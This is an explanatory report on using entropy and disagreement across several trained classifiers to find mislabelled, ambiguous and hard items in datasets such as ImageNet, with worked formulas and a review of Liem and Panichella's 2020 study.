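# Prediction Entropy Across Independently Trained Models: Finding Ambiguous Labels, Hard Cases and Errors

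## What are test oracles, label errors and ambiguous cases?

Prediction entropy across independently trained models measures how much the answers of several machine learning models vary for the same input. Researchers use it to find items in a dataset that are worth rechecking, such as pictures that show two things at once, inputs with too little information, and records whose stored answer may be wrong. The method draws on two older fields, software testing for the problem of deciding whether a program's output is correct, and information theory for the measure.

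### The oracle problem

A test runs a program on an input and checks the output. The test oracle is whatever does the checking. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines it as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviours of the system under test, and traces the term to work by William Howden in 1978.

One of their examples is a program that squares its input. Given 7, it should return 49, and the oracle is a line of arithmetic. A tester with no independent way to multiply can still check that the output is never negative and that 7 and −7 give the same result. These checks form a partial oracle, which catches some faults but would pass a program that returns 48 for both inputs. For most real programs, the tester is in this position or a worse one, a difficulty known as the oracle problem. When specifications and partial checks can't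 settle whether an output is correct, a person has to look at it and decide.

Barr and colleagues judge an oracle by comparing it with an imaginary one that always gives the right answer. They call this imaginary oracle the "ground truth", and nobody can know it except in trivial cases. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct.

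Language models can now write an oracle for a program or act as one, as the review *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) describes, but for many programs there is still no easy way to know the right answer in advance. According to the review, two oracles can also look identical but have different justifications.

### Labels as the oracle

A supervised model learns from examples that pair an input with the desired answer, and its developers test it on further pairs that they held back from training. The recorded answer is the reference label, and developers check an output by comparing it with the label. *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them* (Liem and Panichella, 2020) points out that this is very different from ordinary software, where a developer may decide on the oracle after writing the program. In supervised learning, the answers must exist first because the program is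 learned from them. One could argue that such a system has no oracle problem while a team trains and evaluates it. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (Seca, 2021) says that "the data is considered the oracle."

Labels don't solve the oracle problem for new inputs, which have none. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) lists identifying an oracle among the field's key problems, made harder because many learning algorithms are probabilistic programs. Existing labels can also be wrong, because the people who write them make mistakes. Practitioners often call these labels "ground truth", the phrase that Barr and colleagues reserve for the ideal oracle nobody has.

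The rate of label errors is known fairly well for ImageNet, a large collection of Internet photographs that crowd workers sorted into object categories. Its standard validation set has 50,000 images with one label each. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) uses a later annotation of the whole set, done from scratch, and counts 11.1% of the original labels as wrong. A further 30% of the images show several labelled objects, although the original set records only one. A second relabelling, done by a different procedure, puts the share of wrong labels at 15.7%, and the two agree on whether a given label is right for only 86% of images. The relabellings used to count the original oracle's errors are also oracles and contain errors of their own.

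A wrong label and a missing second label are different defects. If the photograph shows a lemon and the label is "lime", the check accepts a wrong answer and rejects the right one, so it is neither sound nor complete. If the photograph shows a dog on a sofa and the only label is "sofa", the check is sound because it accepts only correct answers, but incomplete because it rejects "dog". Proofreading that label will not find a mistake, since "sofa" is correct.

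### The entropy of one prediction

A classifier is a model that assigns inputs to categories, or classes. It usually outputs a list of probabilities, one for each class, that add up to 1. For ImageNet, the list has a thousand entries. The class with the highest probability is the model's top answer. A right-or-wrong score depends only on the top answer, so a model that assigns 0.99 to "dog" gets the same score as one that assigns 0.4 to "dog" and 0.35 to "sofa".

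Shannon entropy condenses such a list into one number. With *pᵢ* for the probability of class *i*, it is

H = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

and the unit is the bit. For a fair coin both probabilities are ½ and log₂ ½ is −1, so each side contributes half a bit and the entropy is 1 bit. For a certain outcome, one probability is 1 and the others are 0. The logarithm of 1 is 0, classes with zero probability count for nothing, and the entropy is 0 bits. Between these lies, for example, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, at about 0.47 bits. Entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely, and that maximum grows with the number of classes: 2 bits for four classes, just under 10 for a thousand.

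A prediction can have low entropy, with its probability concentrated on few classes, and still be wrong. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows two ImageNet test images that a strong network misclassified, one as "typewriter keyboard" with 83% probability and the other as "stone wall" with 88%.

### Four reasons for a mismatch

In a family photo collection where every picture has exactly one tag, a classifier's top answer may differ from a picture's tag for at least four reasons.

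The tag may be a label error, as when someone tags a picture of a lemon "lime" and the classifier correctly predicts "lemon". Such errors are rarely random. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024), a comparison of methods for finding difficult training examples, notes that some wrong labels are more likely than others given the class or the individual sample. For example, people mislabel lemons as limes far more often than as tractors.

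Or the picture is an ambiguous case, like the dog asleep on the sofa. The tag is "sofa", the classifier predicts "dog", and both are defensible. They differ because each picture gets one tag, not because anyone made a mistake.

It may also be a hard case, such as a cat behind a curtain with only its tail and one ear showing. People who look long enough agree on the one correct answer, but models tend to miss it.

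In the last situation, the input lacks the information needed to choose the label. For example, the tags might distinguish red apples from green ones when the photograph is black and white. The person who tagged it knew the colour from seeing the apple in the kitchen. Seca gives the example of a model that must predict temperatures without data on whether it is summer or winter. This situation is easy to confuse with the ambiguous case, but a better photograph would have shown the apple's one true colour, whereas the photograph of the dog and the sofa would contain both objects however good it was.

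A label error needs a corrected label, an ambiguous case needs a label that allows two answers, a hard case needs a better model, and missing information needs a better input. All four are scored the same way, as a mismatch between the model's answer and the label. Guo points out that a model fails repeatedly on both wrongly labeled images and hard ones, so counting failures does not distinguish them.

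*Dissecting Sample Hardness* instead uses three broad types: mislabelled examples, outliers that lie outside the expected data, and atypical examples. This report groups the second and third together as hard cases, but separating them is useful for someone cleaning training data. None of the three types covers a photograph with two right answers, which matters a good deal when the purpose is to judge the label as well as the model.

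### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine learning has older terms for two sources of doubt. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input or the task and remains however good the model is, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and could be reduced. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may think both answers equally likely in each case, so the entropy is 1 bit for both questions. A dictionary settles the second question, but nothing comparable settles the first. The entropy of a single distribution is therefore not enough to tell which kind of uncertainty produced it.

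At first sight, the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty fits the four reasons well. A hard case looks epistemic, since training on more half-hidden cats should help. An ambiguous case looks aleatoric, because if taggers choose "dog" or "sofa" more or less by chance, the best even a perfect model can do is divide its probability between them. The black-and-white apple looks aleatoric too.

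But the uncertainty about the apple stops being aleatoric once someone has a colour photograph. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, mention missing colour as one example of an unrecorded variable and use dice to make the same argument. A roll that is pure chance to someone who records nothing else is fully determined for someone who measures every relevant physical quantity. They conclude that the two kinds of uncertainty can be told apart only relative to a given model and given data. The ambiguous case changes in the same way if the instruction becomes "name the animal", because the sofa is no longer a valid answer. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, observe this in conversations with chatbots, where the uncertainty from an underspecified question counts as irreducible until the system asks the user what they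 meant.

Label errors fit the scheme worst, because a picture of a lemon can be mislabelled even when nobody doubts what it shows. Training on such errors, though, makes a model uncertain. For a yes-or-no label, Gruber and colleagues show that the probability a model learns from the recorded labels is the true probability, plus the probability of a false "yes", minus the probability of a false "no". Suppose all pictures of a certain kind show lemons, but taggers labelled one in five "lime". A model that fits the tags perfectly will give "lemon" a probability of 0.8. Its entropy will be 0.72 bits even though nobody would call the picture ambiguous, and training on more pictures from the same taggers will not reduce it.

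More training data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, even though it is usually called the reducible kind. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with a small construction. A hidden bit, 0 or 1, decides the label in region B. In region A, the labels are coin flips unrelated to the hidden bit, and all the training data comes from region A. A model asked about region B faces one bit of uncertainty. A million more examples from region A would not reduce it, but a single example from region B would remove it. This uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, so it is not aleatoric, yet it fails the usual test for epistemic uncertainty, which is that it shrinks with more training data. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere would reduce. Someone with a list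 of suspicious cases can use this distinction to decide which kind of data to collect.

Definitions of epistemic uncertainty also conflict over how to treat disagreement between models. Kirchhof and colleagues consider a learner that has ruled out all but two models of its data, one that predicts "yes" with certainty and one that predicts "no" with certainty. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if defined as how much the remaining models disagree, but near its minimum if defined as how many models remain. Both definitions are valid, so whether model disagreement "measures epistemic uncertainty" depends partly on which one is used.

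### Models as alternative experts

This theory does not identify which items in a dataset to check first. Liem and Panichella proposed a practical shortcut, which is to train or collect several good models, treat each as an expert on the data, and look at the items on which they disagree. They took the idea from differential testing, in which developers run the same input through alternative implementations of a program and compare the outputs. Two models can each be right on 90% of images without being right on the same 90%. If their errors never overlap, exactly one of them is right on 20% of all images. If each model has learned somewhat different aspects of the data, an input on which they disagree may well have more than one aspect worth noticing.

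Seca states that entropy between the predictions of different models is higher where they disagree, and that this heuristic helps to find ambiguous labels and data that is hard to model. Calculating this score requires only the predictions, not labels. Liem and Panichella themselves calculated the entropy of each model's prediction separately.

A label-free score can miss an error like the mislabelled lemon. Good models should all answer "lemon", so the entropy of their answers is zero. Detecting the error takes a label-based score, which compares the models' shared answer with the recorded label. Liem and Panichella also rely on this comparison, reasoning that when several strong models consistently depart from the label, the label may be wrong. Entropy is better suited to the dog on the sofa, provided that some models favour the dog and others the sofa. If all of them have learned to favour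 the dog, the ambiguous picture and the mislabelled one produce the same pattern.

Much therefore depends on how different the models are. "Independently trained" usually means only that each model had its own training run. In the narrowest version, the models share a design and a dataset but differ in their random starting weights. Young notes that groups of separately trained networks are the usual tool for estimating epistemic uncertainty in practice. Liem and Panichella varied the design and kept the data fixed. Guo used a wider range of models, with 103 public classifiers in three families: 67 networks trained on ImageNet's labels, 22 models that learned from pairs of images and text and received no ImageNet training for the task, and 14 that first learned from collections of up to billions of images and then adapted to ImageNet. Language models may come from different developers, though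 those companies can draw on much of the same public text. None of these uses implies statistical independence, which would mean that one model's error on an input doesn't change the probability that another model errs on it.

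## How is entropy across models calculated?

Shannon entropy describes one probability distribution, but a group of models produces several for each input. To get a single score, researchers either count the models' top answers or average their probabilities. The two approaches can rank the same inputs differently, so the list of suspicious cases depends partly on which one they use.

### Votes and averages

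Suppose three models sort inputs into two classes, A and B. For one input, the models assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 to class A, and therefore 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 to class B.

Vote entropy uses only the top answers. Two models vote for A and one for B, so the vote shares are ⅔ and ⅓. With *M* for the number of models and *V(c)* for the number that vote for class *c*, the formula is

vote entropy = −Σ (*V(c)*/*M*) log₂ (*V(c)*/*M*)

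where the sum runs over the classes. The result here is 0.918 bits. It would still be 0.918 if the second model gave A a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.6, because its vote would be the same.

The entropy of the average takes the probabilities into account. Write *pₘ(c)* for the probability that model *m* gives class *c*, and *p̄(c)* for the mean of these over all the models. For class A the mean is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.567, and for class B it is 0.433. The entropy of this averaged prediction is

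H(*p̄*) = −Σ *p̄(c)* log₂ *p̄(c)*

which comes to 0.987 bits, close to the two-class maximum of 1.

The average entropy reverses the two steps, so that each model's entropy comes first and the mean second. The three models have entropies of 0.469, 0.971 and 0.722 bits, with a mean of 0.721. Subtracting this from the entropy of the average leaves the disagreement term, 0.267 bits. (The rounded figures give 0.266, but the unrounded difference is 0.2665.)

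The disagreement term is also called mutual information, and it measures how much learning which model gave an answer reduces uncertainty about that answer, on average. If we pick one of the three models at random and draw an answer according to its probabilities, the uncertainty about the answer is 0.987 bits when we don't know which model we picked. Learning which model it was lowers this to 0.721 bits on average, a reduction of 0.267 bits.

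### Why the disagreement term is never negative

So far the disagreement term is only the result of a subtraction. A short derivation shows what it measures. In the formula for H(*p̄*), replace the *p̄(c)* in front of the logarithm with the mean that defines it:

H(*p̄*) = (1/*M*) Σₘ [ −Σ *pₘ(c)* log₂ *p̄(c)* ]

The outer sum runs over the models and the inner one over the classes. The expression in brackets combines one model's probabilities with the logarithm of the average. Since log₂ *p̄(c)* equals log₂ *pₘ(c)* minus log₂ (*pₘ(c)*/*p̄(c)*), it splits into two parts:

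−Σ *pₘ(c)* log₂ *p̄(c)* = H(*pₘ*) + Σ *pₘ(c)* log₂ (*pₘ(c)*/*p̄(c)*)

The first part is the model's own entropy. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, here from the model to the average. Call it *Dₘ*. Taking the mean over the models gives

H(*p̄*) = (1/*M*) Σₘ H(*pₘ*) + (1/*M*) Σₘ *Dₘ*

or in words, the entropy of the average equals the average entropy plus the disagreement term. The disagreement term is therefore the models' mean divergence from their own average.

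None of these divergences can be negative. For every positive number *x*, the natural logarithm of *x* is at most *x* − 1, with equality only at *x* = 1. If we set *x* = *p̄(c)*/*pₘ(c)*, multiply both sides by *pₘ(c)* and sum over the classes to which the model gives nonzero probability, the left side becomes −*Dₘ*, apart from a positive constant that converts the units to bits. The right side becomes the sum of the average probabilities for those classes, which is at most 1, minus the sum of the model's own probabilities, which is exactly 1. The right side is therefore at most zero, so *Dₘ* is at least zero. It equals zero only if the model's probabilities match the average in every class, and the disagreement term is zero only if every model's probabilities do.

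In the example, the three divergences are 0.389, 0.003 and 0.407 bits. The middle model contributes almost nothing because its probability of 0.6 is close to the average of 0.567.

The proof depends on averaging probabilities. Some software instead averages a network's raw scores, or logits, before turning them into probabilities, and Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, warn that this changes the resulting confidence. With two classes, averaging logits amounts to averaging the log odds. In the example, this would put class A at 0.6 instead of 0.567 and the difference at 0.250 bits instead of 0.267. The difference can even be negative. If one model gives A a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.999999, averaging their log odds puts A at about 0.999. That prediction has an entropy of about 0.01 bits, well below the models' average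 entropy of 0.5 bits.

### Three extreme cases

With four models and two classes, the scores separate some situations and merge others. All values in the table are in bits.

| Predictions | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement term | Vote entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four models give 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Depends on the tie-breaking rule |
| Two are certain of A, two of B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
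| All four are certain of the same wrong class | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The entropy of the average is the same in the first two rows. For the photograph of a dog on a sofa, each model in the first row divides its probability between the two answers, while each model in the second prefers one answer, though not all prefer the same one. The disagreement term detects only the second case, but someone looking for ambiguous labels would want to find both.

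The disagreement term became popular for a different aim, active learning, in which a program chooses which unlabelled examples a person should label next. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that choosing by the entropy of the average would direct labelling effort to inputs that stay noisy however much the model learns. The disagreement term leaves those inputs out, which suits active learning, but an auditor who uses it will miss ambiguous examples for which every model gives a similarly uncertain prediction. The entropy of the average therefore seems the better default for checking labels, with the disagreement term in a second column to indicate why the entropy is high.

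Many researchers treat average entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement term as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, as *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) does. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) questions this interpretation. The two parts add up to the total entropy whether or not the interpretation is right.

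The third row shows the serious failure. The four models are all certain of the same wrong answer, so every score is zero, just as it would be if they were right. Averaging in more models that make the same mistake would not help.

A milder weakness is that the disagreement term can be small even when models have different top answers. If two models give A probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the term is only 0.029 bits. Gillis and Trappenberg describe this as a known limitation when predictions are spread out yet distinct. One alternative is to average the Kullback–Leibler divergence over all pairs of models. This average responds more strongly to differences but has no upper limit, so tiny probabilities can dominate it. Suppose one model gives A and B half each while another gives B one chance in a thousand. The divergence from the first model to the second is about 4 bits. If the second model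 lowers its estimate to one in a million, the divergence rises to about 9 bits, although its prediction has barely changed in practical terms. The disagreement term for this pair rises only from 0.306 to 0.311 bits.

### From query by committee to deep ensembles

In *Query by Committee* (1992), Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed using disagreement between models to choose the next training example. They trained an even number of "students" on the same data and looked for an input that half of them classified as positive and half as negative. Then they asked a teacher for the right answer, added the labeled input to the data and repeated the process.

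Their simplest illustration is a guessing game. The teacher has a hidden number between 0 and 1 and tells the learner whether it is higher or lower than each query. Each student guesses a random number from the interval that earlier answers leave possible. Two students disagree about a query only if it lies between their guesses, so the answer always narrows the remaining interval. With many students, a query that splits them evenly lies close to the middle. The answer then removes about half the interval and gives about one bit of information, the most that a yes-or-no answer can supply on average. Random queries do worse as the game goes on, because more of them fall outside the remaining interval and add nothing.

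The teacher in this game is always right, and every question has one answer that a student could in principle learn. Students can therefore disagree only because they don't know enough yet. Real datasets have wrong labels and questions with two answers, so disagreement there is much weaker evidence that the students have more to learn.

In *Committee-Based Sampling for Training Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dagan and Engelson (1995) applied the idea to models that output probabilities and tested it on labeling words as nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. Their committee consisted of variants of one model, drawn at random from those that were plausible given the existing training data. *Committee-Based Sample Selection For Probabilistic Classifiers* (Argamon-Engelson and Dagan, 1999), a longer paper by the same two researchers, gives the vote entropy formula and explains that the 1995 method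 requested a label with probability proportional to vote entropy.

They use an example about coloured coins to argue for votes. Four models estimate the probability that a coin of each colour lands heads. The vote entropy and average entropy values in the table are theirs, and the last column applies the formula above to the same estimates.

| Coin | The four estimates | Vote entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement term |
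|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.55, 0.55, 0.60, 0.60 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.002 |
| Blue | 0.45, 0.45, 0.55, 0.55 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.007 |
| Green | 0.48, 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.123 |

The red coin is nearly unpredictable, but all the models give heads the higher probability, and further flips are unlikely to change that. It is still unclear which side of the blue coin is more likely. Average entropy is nearly the same for both coins, whereas vote entropy is at its minimum for the red coin and its two-class maximum for the blue coin. This is a good argument for using vote entropy to choose which coin to study.

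The case for vote entropy is less convincing when the goal is to find problems in a dataset. The disagreement term ranks green first, at about 17 times the value for blue, because the models' estimates for green are far apart. Blue gets the maximum vote entropy only because its estimates fall slightly on either side of one half. If the two lower estimates rose from 0.45 to 0.51, its vote entropy would drop from 1 bit to 0. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan mention that other researchers had suggested using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to the mean, which is the same as the disagreement term, but they see no clear advantage in it over vote entropy.

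Deep ensembles brought the averaged scores into common use with neural networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train several networks separately, five by default, and average their probabilities. Every network sees the whole training set, but starts from different random weights and receives the examples in a different order. They found that giving each network its own random resample of the data made the results worse, and suggest that this is because a network trained on a resample sees only about 63% of the distinct examples.

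They also used the individual networks to find the examples on which the ensemble agrees or disagrees most. Their disagreement score adds up the models' divergences from the average, so it is *M* times the disagreement term and ranks inputs in the same order. They trained networks on handwritten digits and then tested them on letters. The entropy of the average rose on these unfamiliar inputs as the ensemble grew, as desired. But agreement was highest for the letter I, which looks like the digit 1. No digit class is correct for a letter, so this is close to the third extreme case in practice.

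Language models that write free text have no fixed list of classes to average over. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, keep the subtraction but replace entropy with differences in meaning. They measure how much one model's answers differ from other models' answers, then subtract how much its own repeated answers differ from each other. Unlike the entropy version, this result can be negative. For example, suppose two answers count as similar only if they are identical. The first model answers "Paris" half the time and "Lyon" and "Nice" a quarter of the time each, while a second model always answers "Paris". The first model's answers differ from the second's in 50% of pairs but from each other in 62.5%, so the result is −0.125.

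### How the number of models affects the score

Vote entropy depends only on how the votes divide, so a small group of models can produce only a few values. Four models can all agree (0 bits), split three to one (0.811 bits), split two to two (1 bit), split two to one to one (1.5 bits), or give four different answers (2 bits). With only two classes, only the first three outcomes are possible.

Ties are therefore common. Four models would sort the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set into at most five groups, five models into at most seven, and six into at most eleven. If 3,000 images share the top score and a reviewer has time for 500, vote entropy can't be used to choose among them. Scores based on averaged probabilities can take any value in their range, so they can order the images within a tied group if the probabilities are available.

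A small group can also miss disagreement by chance. Suppose that half of all the models one might train would answer "dog" and half "sofa", and that each model's answer is independent of the others. Four such models will all agree one time in eight, giving a vote entropy of zero. Their average vote entropy is 0.78 bits, compared with 1 bit for the whole population. With ten models, the average is 0.92 bits, and all ten agree only one time in 512. Real models are less independent than this, so small groups may do worse.

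Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan obtained excellent results in their tagging experiments with only two models, selecting an example whenever the two disagreed. They only needed to determine whether each example should be labeled, and missing one did little harm because more would follow. An auditor, however, needs a ranking and may never return to an item ranked last in the first pass.

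Some researchers divide entropy by its largest possible value to put scores on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had six language models assign one of 30 labels to each remark by a tutor. They divided vote entropy by log₂ 6, so the score is 1 if all six models choose different labels. For a yes-or-no question, dividing by log₂ 6 would cap the score at 0.39, because the models can give only two different answers. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan avoid this by dividing by the logarithm of the number of models or the number of classes, whichever is smaller.

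Normalised scores from groups of different sizes still aren't comparable. With many classes, a three-to-one split among four models scores 0.41 and an even split among six scores 0.39. The even split has the higher entropy before normalisation, at 1 bit against 0.811 bits. A project that adds models partway through should recalculate the earlier scores with the larger group.

### Scores with and without the label

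None of these scores uses the recorded label, so changing it does not affect them if the models stay fixed. If someone randomly shuffled the labels in a perfectly labeled dataset, each input would keep the same entropy, and the thousand highest-entropy inputs would be the same. A threshold on entropy alone therefore cannot be used to distinguish a correct label from a wrong one on the same input.

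Entropy can still help find label errors if people mislabel the same pictures that the models disagree on. This is plausible for confusing pictures but not for accidental clicks, and we can't tell from the formulas how often it happens. Changing a training label and retraining could also change the predictions, but the entropy would then be calculated from a new set of models.

A simple label-based score is −log₂ *p̄(y)*, where *y* is the recorded label. The score is high when the models give that label a low average probability. In the three-model example, it is 0.819 bits if the label is A and 1.206 if it is B. The entropy of the average is 0.987 bits in both cases because it is the mean of those two scores, weighted by the average probabilities of 0.567 and 0.433. Entropy is thus the expected label-based score before the label is seen, if the averaged prediction is accurate.

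The two kinds of score differ most when the models are confident. Suppose the models give the picture of a lemon an average probability of 0.99 for "lemon" and 0.01 for "lime". The entropy is 0.08 bits whatever the label, but the label-based score is 0.01 bits if the label is "lemon" and 6.64 bits if it is "lime".

Together, the two scores divide a dataset into four groups. In the table, entropy means the entropy of the models' average probabilities, and a label agrees with the models if it is the class with the highest average probability.

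| | Label agrees with the models | Label conflicts with the models |
|---|---|---|
| **Low entropy** | Usually an easy input with a sound label, but possibly a mistake that the label and the models share | Possible label error, a second valid answer that all the models prefer, or a mistake that the models share |
| **High entropy** | Possible ambiguous or hard case, where the label may be only one of several valid answers | Possible ambiguous or hard case, missing information, or a label error on a difficult input |

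Liem and Panichella found ImageNet pictures that fit both cells on the right. In one, all four of their models predicted "baseball" with high confidence, while the label was "bucket". The label is not an error, because the picture also contains a bucket, though it is less prominent. In the other, the label was "kneepad", but the automatic cropping had removed everything except a white patch, and the models' predictions had high entropy. Changing that label would not help, because the problem is in the input.

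## What did the 2020 ImageNet study do and find?

The kneepad and bucket pictures come from a six-page workshop paper by Liem and Panichella. They looked for faults in ImageNet's labels, its classes and the way software prepares its images. To find them, they compared the outputs of four image classifiers and searched a dictionary for related class names. Entropy contributed less to their results than one might expect.

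### From 50,000 images to 2,269

The four networks came from two families, VGG (VGG16 and VGG19) and ResNet (ResNet50 and ResNet101). The number in each name is the network's depth in layers. All four were trained on the same ImageNet training set of more than 1.2 million pictures. Liem and Panichella ran each pretrained network on all 50,000 validation images and calculated the Shannon entropy of every prediction.

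They then used the labels to narrow the set, keeping an image only if none of the four networks placed the recorded label among its five most probable classes. This left 2,269 images, or 4.5%. This kind of filter is a failure screen, meaning that it keeps only the examples that chosen models get wrong.

Keras, the software library that supplied the networks, lists their top-five accuracies as 90.1%, 90.0%, 92.1% and 92.8%. At those rates, if their errors were independent, all four would miss about 3 of the 50,000 images. ResNet101, the most accurate, misses about 3,600, and 63% of those are also missed by all three other networks. Either something is wrong with these images or their labels, or the networks share a weakness, and we can't tell which from the screen.

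The screen also discards many of the images for which entropy is most useful. A good network will probably put both "dog" and "sofa" in its top five for a photograph of a dog on a sofa, so the screen discards the image whichever of the two is the label. It probably also discards a lemon labelled "lime", since one network that ranks "lime" fifth is enough. Liem and Panichella show how lenient the top-five measure is with an imaginary system that gives every image a 99% probability of showing a triceratops. The system would get a perfect score as long as the right class was always among its next four guesses.

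### Related classes in WordNet

A mismatch matters less if the two classes are nearly the same thing, but ImageNet's scoring treats "beer bottle" and "standard poodle" as equally wrong answers for a miniature poodle. To see which mistakes might be excusable, Liem and Panichella looked up the thousand class names in WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and that supplied ImageNet's classes. They list 11 pairs of synonyms (two names for one thing), 6 of homonyms (one name for two things) and 2 of meronyms (a part and its whole).

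At least four of the eleven pairs in the synonym list match words rather than anything visible in a picture. "Loggerhead turtle" and "Caretta" are two names for a single class in the official class list, ImageNet's *browse synsets*, so no model could confuse them. "Cock" is paired with "hammer", but ImageNet's cock is a bird, listed just before "hen". In Open English Wordnet, a successor to the original database, the two words share an entry only for the part of a gun that strikes the percussion cap. "Fly" and "wing" share an entry as verbs that mean to travel through the air, according to the University of Hamburg's *Synset omw.01940403-v*, but ImageNet's fly is an insect. Liem and Panichella also pair "ringlet" with "coil", but ImageNet's ringlet is a butterfly.

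Most of the homonyms are harmless to a network that learns classes as numbered outputs. "Crane" is the name of two classes, a bird and a machine, but the shared name makes no difference to such a network because it doesn't use the names. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) points out that shared names are a problem for some newer models, which classify an image by comparing it with the text of each class name.

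The dictionary search also missed a lot. The only part-whole pairs it found were palace and castle, and castle and stone wall. Kisel and colleagues add car wheel and sports car, and space bar and computer keyboard. They started from classes that a strong network often got wrong, used software to group them and reviewed the groups by hand. They found 151 problematic classes in 48 groups. So a dictionary search can suggest why two classes get confused, but it is a poor way to find all the classes that get confused.

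### Four patterns

Liem and Panichella describe four patterns, two for single images and two for whole classes.

If all four networks miss the label and their predictions have high entropy, the image may show no clear object. Liem and Panichella give the example of a kneepad image that was cropped to a white patch, because the networks accept only squares of 224 by 224 pixels. The people who labelled it had seen the whole image. Liem and Panichella call this image an outlier, so most high-entropy images in the screened set presumably still contain something.

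If all four networks miss the label but agree on another answer with low entropy, some other object may stand out more than the labelled one. For the bucket image, every network gave "baseball" a probability that rounds to 1.0. A reviewer who sees only the label and the shared answer might mistake this for a label error.

The third pattern is that the networks repeatedly fail on certain classes. For 18 of the 50 velvet images (36%), no network had "velvet" in its top five, which is eight times the rate for the whole validation set. "Spotlight" and "letter opener" follow with 16 of 50 each. As Liem and Panichella observe, velvet is a material, and it usually appears as part of some other object. If a velvet purse is labeled "velvet", the label is correct, but a network that answers "purse" is also right. Correcting individual labels would not help with this class, because the problem is that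 "velvet" and "purse" were made competing classes.

For the last pattern, they counted how often a network's top answer was one class when the label was another, for each pair of classes. The most common confusion was "notebook" for images labeled "laptop", which occurred 114 times across the four networks, or in 57% of their 200 predictions on the 50 laptop images. This count must include images from outside the screened set, because even velvet, the worst class, had only 18 images in that set, and four networks make only 72 predictions on 18 images.

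The class definitions are probably more at fault than the networks. WordNet defines a laptop as "a portable computer small enough to use in your lap" and a notebook as "a small compact portable computer", so every laptop is also a notebook. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text, on ImageNet's training images. It classified 45% of the laptops as notebooks and only 36% as laptops. They see little alternative to merging the two classes or accepting either label as correct.

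The next most common confusion, which occurred 102 times, was between two classes that are both called "maillot". Nielsen (2018), in *Linking ImageNet WordNet Synsets with Wikidata*, had already reported this problem after comparing ImageNet's images with WordNet's definitions by hand. One maillot is a woman's one-piece bathing suit and the other is "tights for dancers or gymnasts", but ImageNet's images for the tights also show bathing suits. He found the same fault in "sunglass", which WordNet defines as a lens for starting fires but ImageNet illustrates with sunglasses. In both cases, two classes with different definitions have the same kind of picture. Liem and Panichella's count picked up the maillot problem without anyone reading definitions, and its agreement with Nielsen's report is modest evidence that pair counts work.

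### Entropy within a model and between models

Liem and Panichella calculated entropy within each network's prediction, whereas Seca describes the method as entropy between the predictions of different models. The 2020 paper does not calculate entropy between models, and it reports no entropy values of either kind. It does report the networks' predicted labels for the bucket image and their five highest probabilities for one velvet image and two laptop images, which is enough to compare the two versions.

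Each cell below shows a network's top answer and the entropy of its prediction, in bits. Where the entropy is a range, the lower figure comes from treating the 995 classes outside the top five as one class, and the upper figure comes from spreading the leftover probability evenly over them.

| Label | VGG16 | VGG19 | ResNet50 | ResNet101 | Vote entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket | baseball, about 0 | baseball, about 0 | baseball, about 0 | baseball, about 0 | 0 |
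| Velvet | wallet, 2.1–2.7 | doormat, 2.3–3.6 | doormat, 0.7–1.1 | purse, 1.3–1.7 | 1.5 |
| Laptop, first image | laptop, 0.3 | laptop, 0.2 | laptop, under 0.1 | laptop, under 0.1 | 0 |
| Laptop, second image | notebook, 1.3–1.7 | notebook, 1.4–2.0 | notebook, 1.3–1.7 | notebook, 0.9–1.0 | 0 |

Only the velvet image has a vote entropy above zero. Two of its votes went to doormat, one to wallet and one to purse, which gives 1.5 bits. Sorting these four images by vote entropy would put velvet first but give no reason to check the bucket or the second laptop, although both have a top answer that conflicts with the label.

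The networks' own entropies give a different order. ResNet50 assigns a probability of 0.90 to "doormat" for the velvet image and 0.72 to "notebook" for the second laptop, so by its entropy alone, the laptop is the more suspicious of the two. ResNet101 labels the velvet image "purse", with a probability of 0.74. Neither network's entropy shows that the other network disagrees. Detecting the disagreement requires a score calculated between models, and none of the paper's rules covers models that are confident and disagree.

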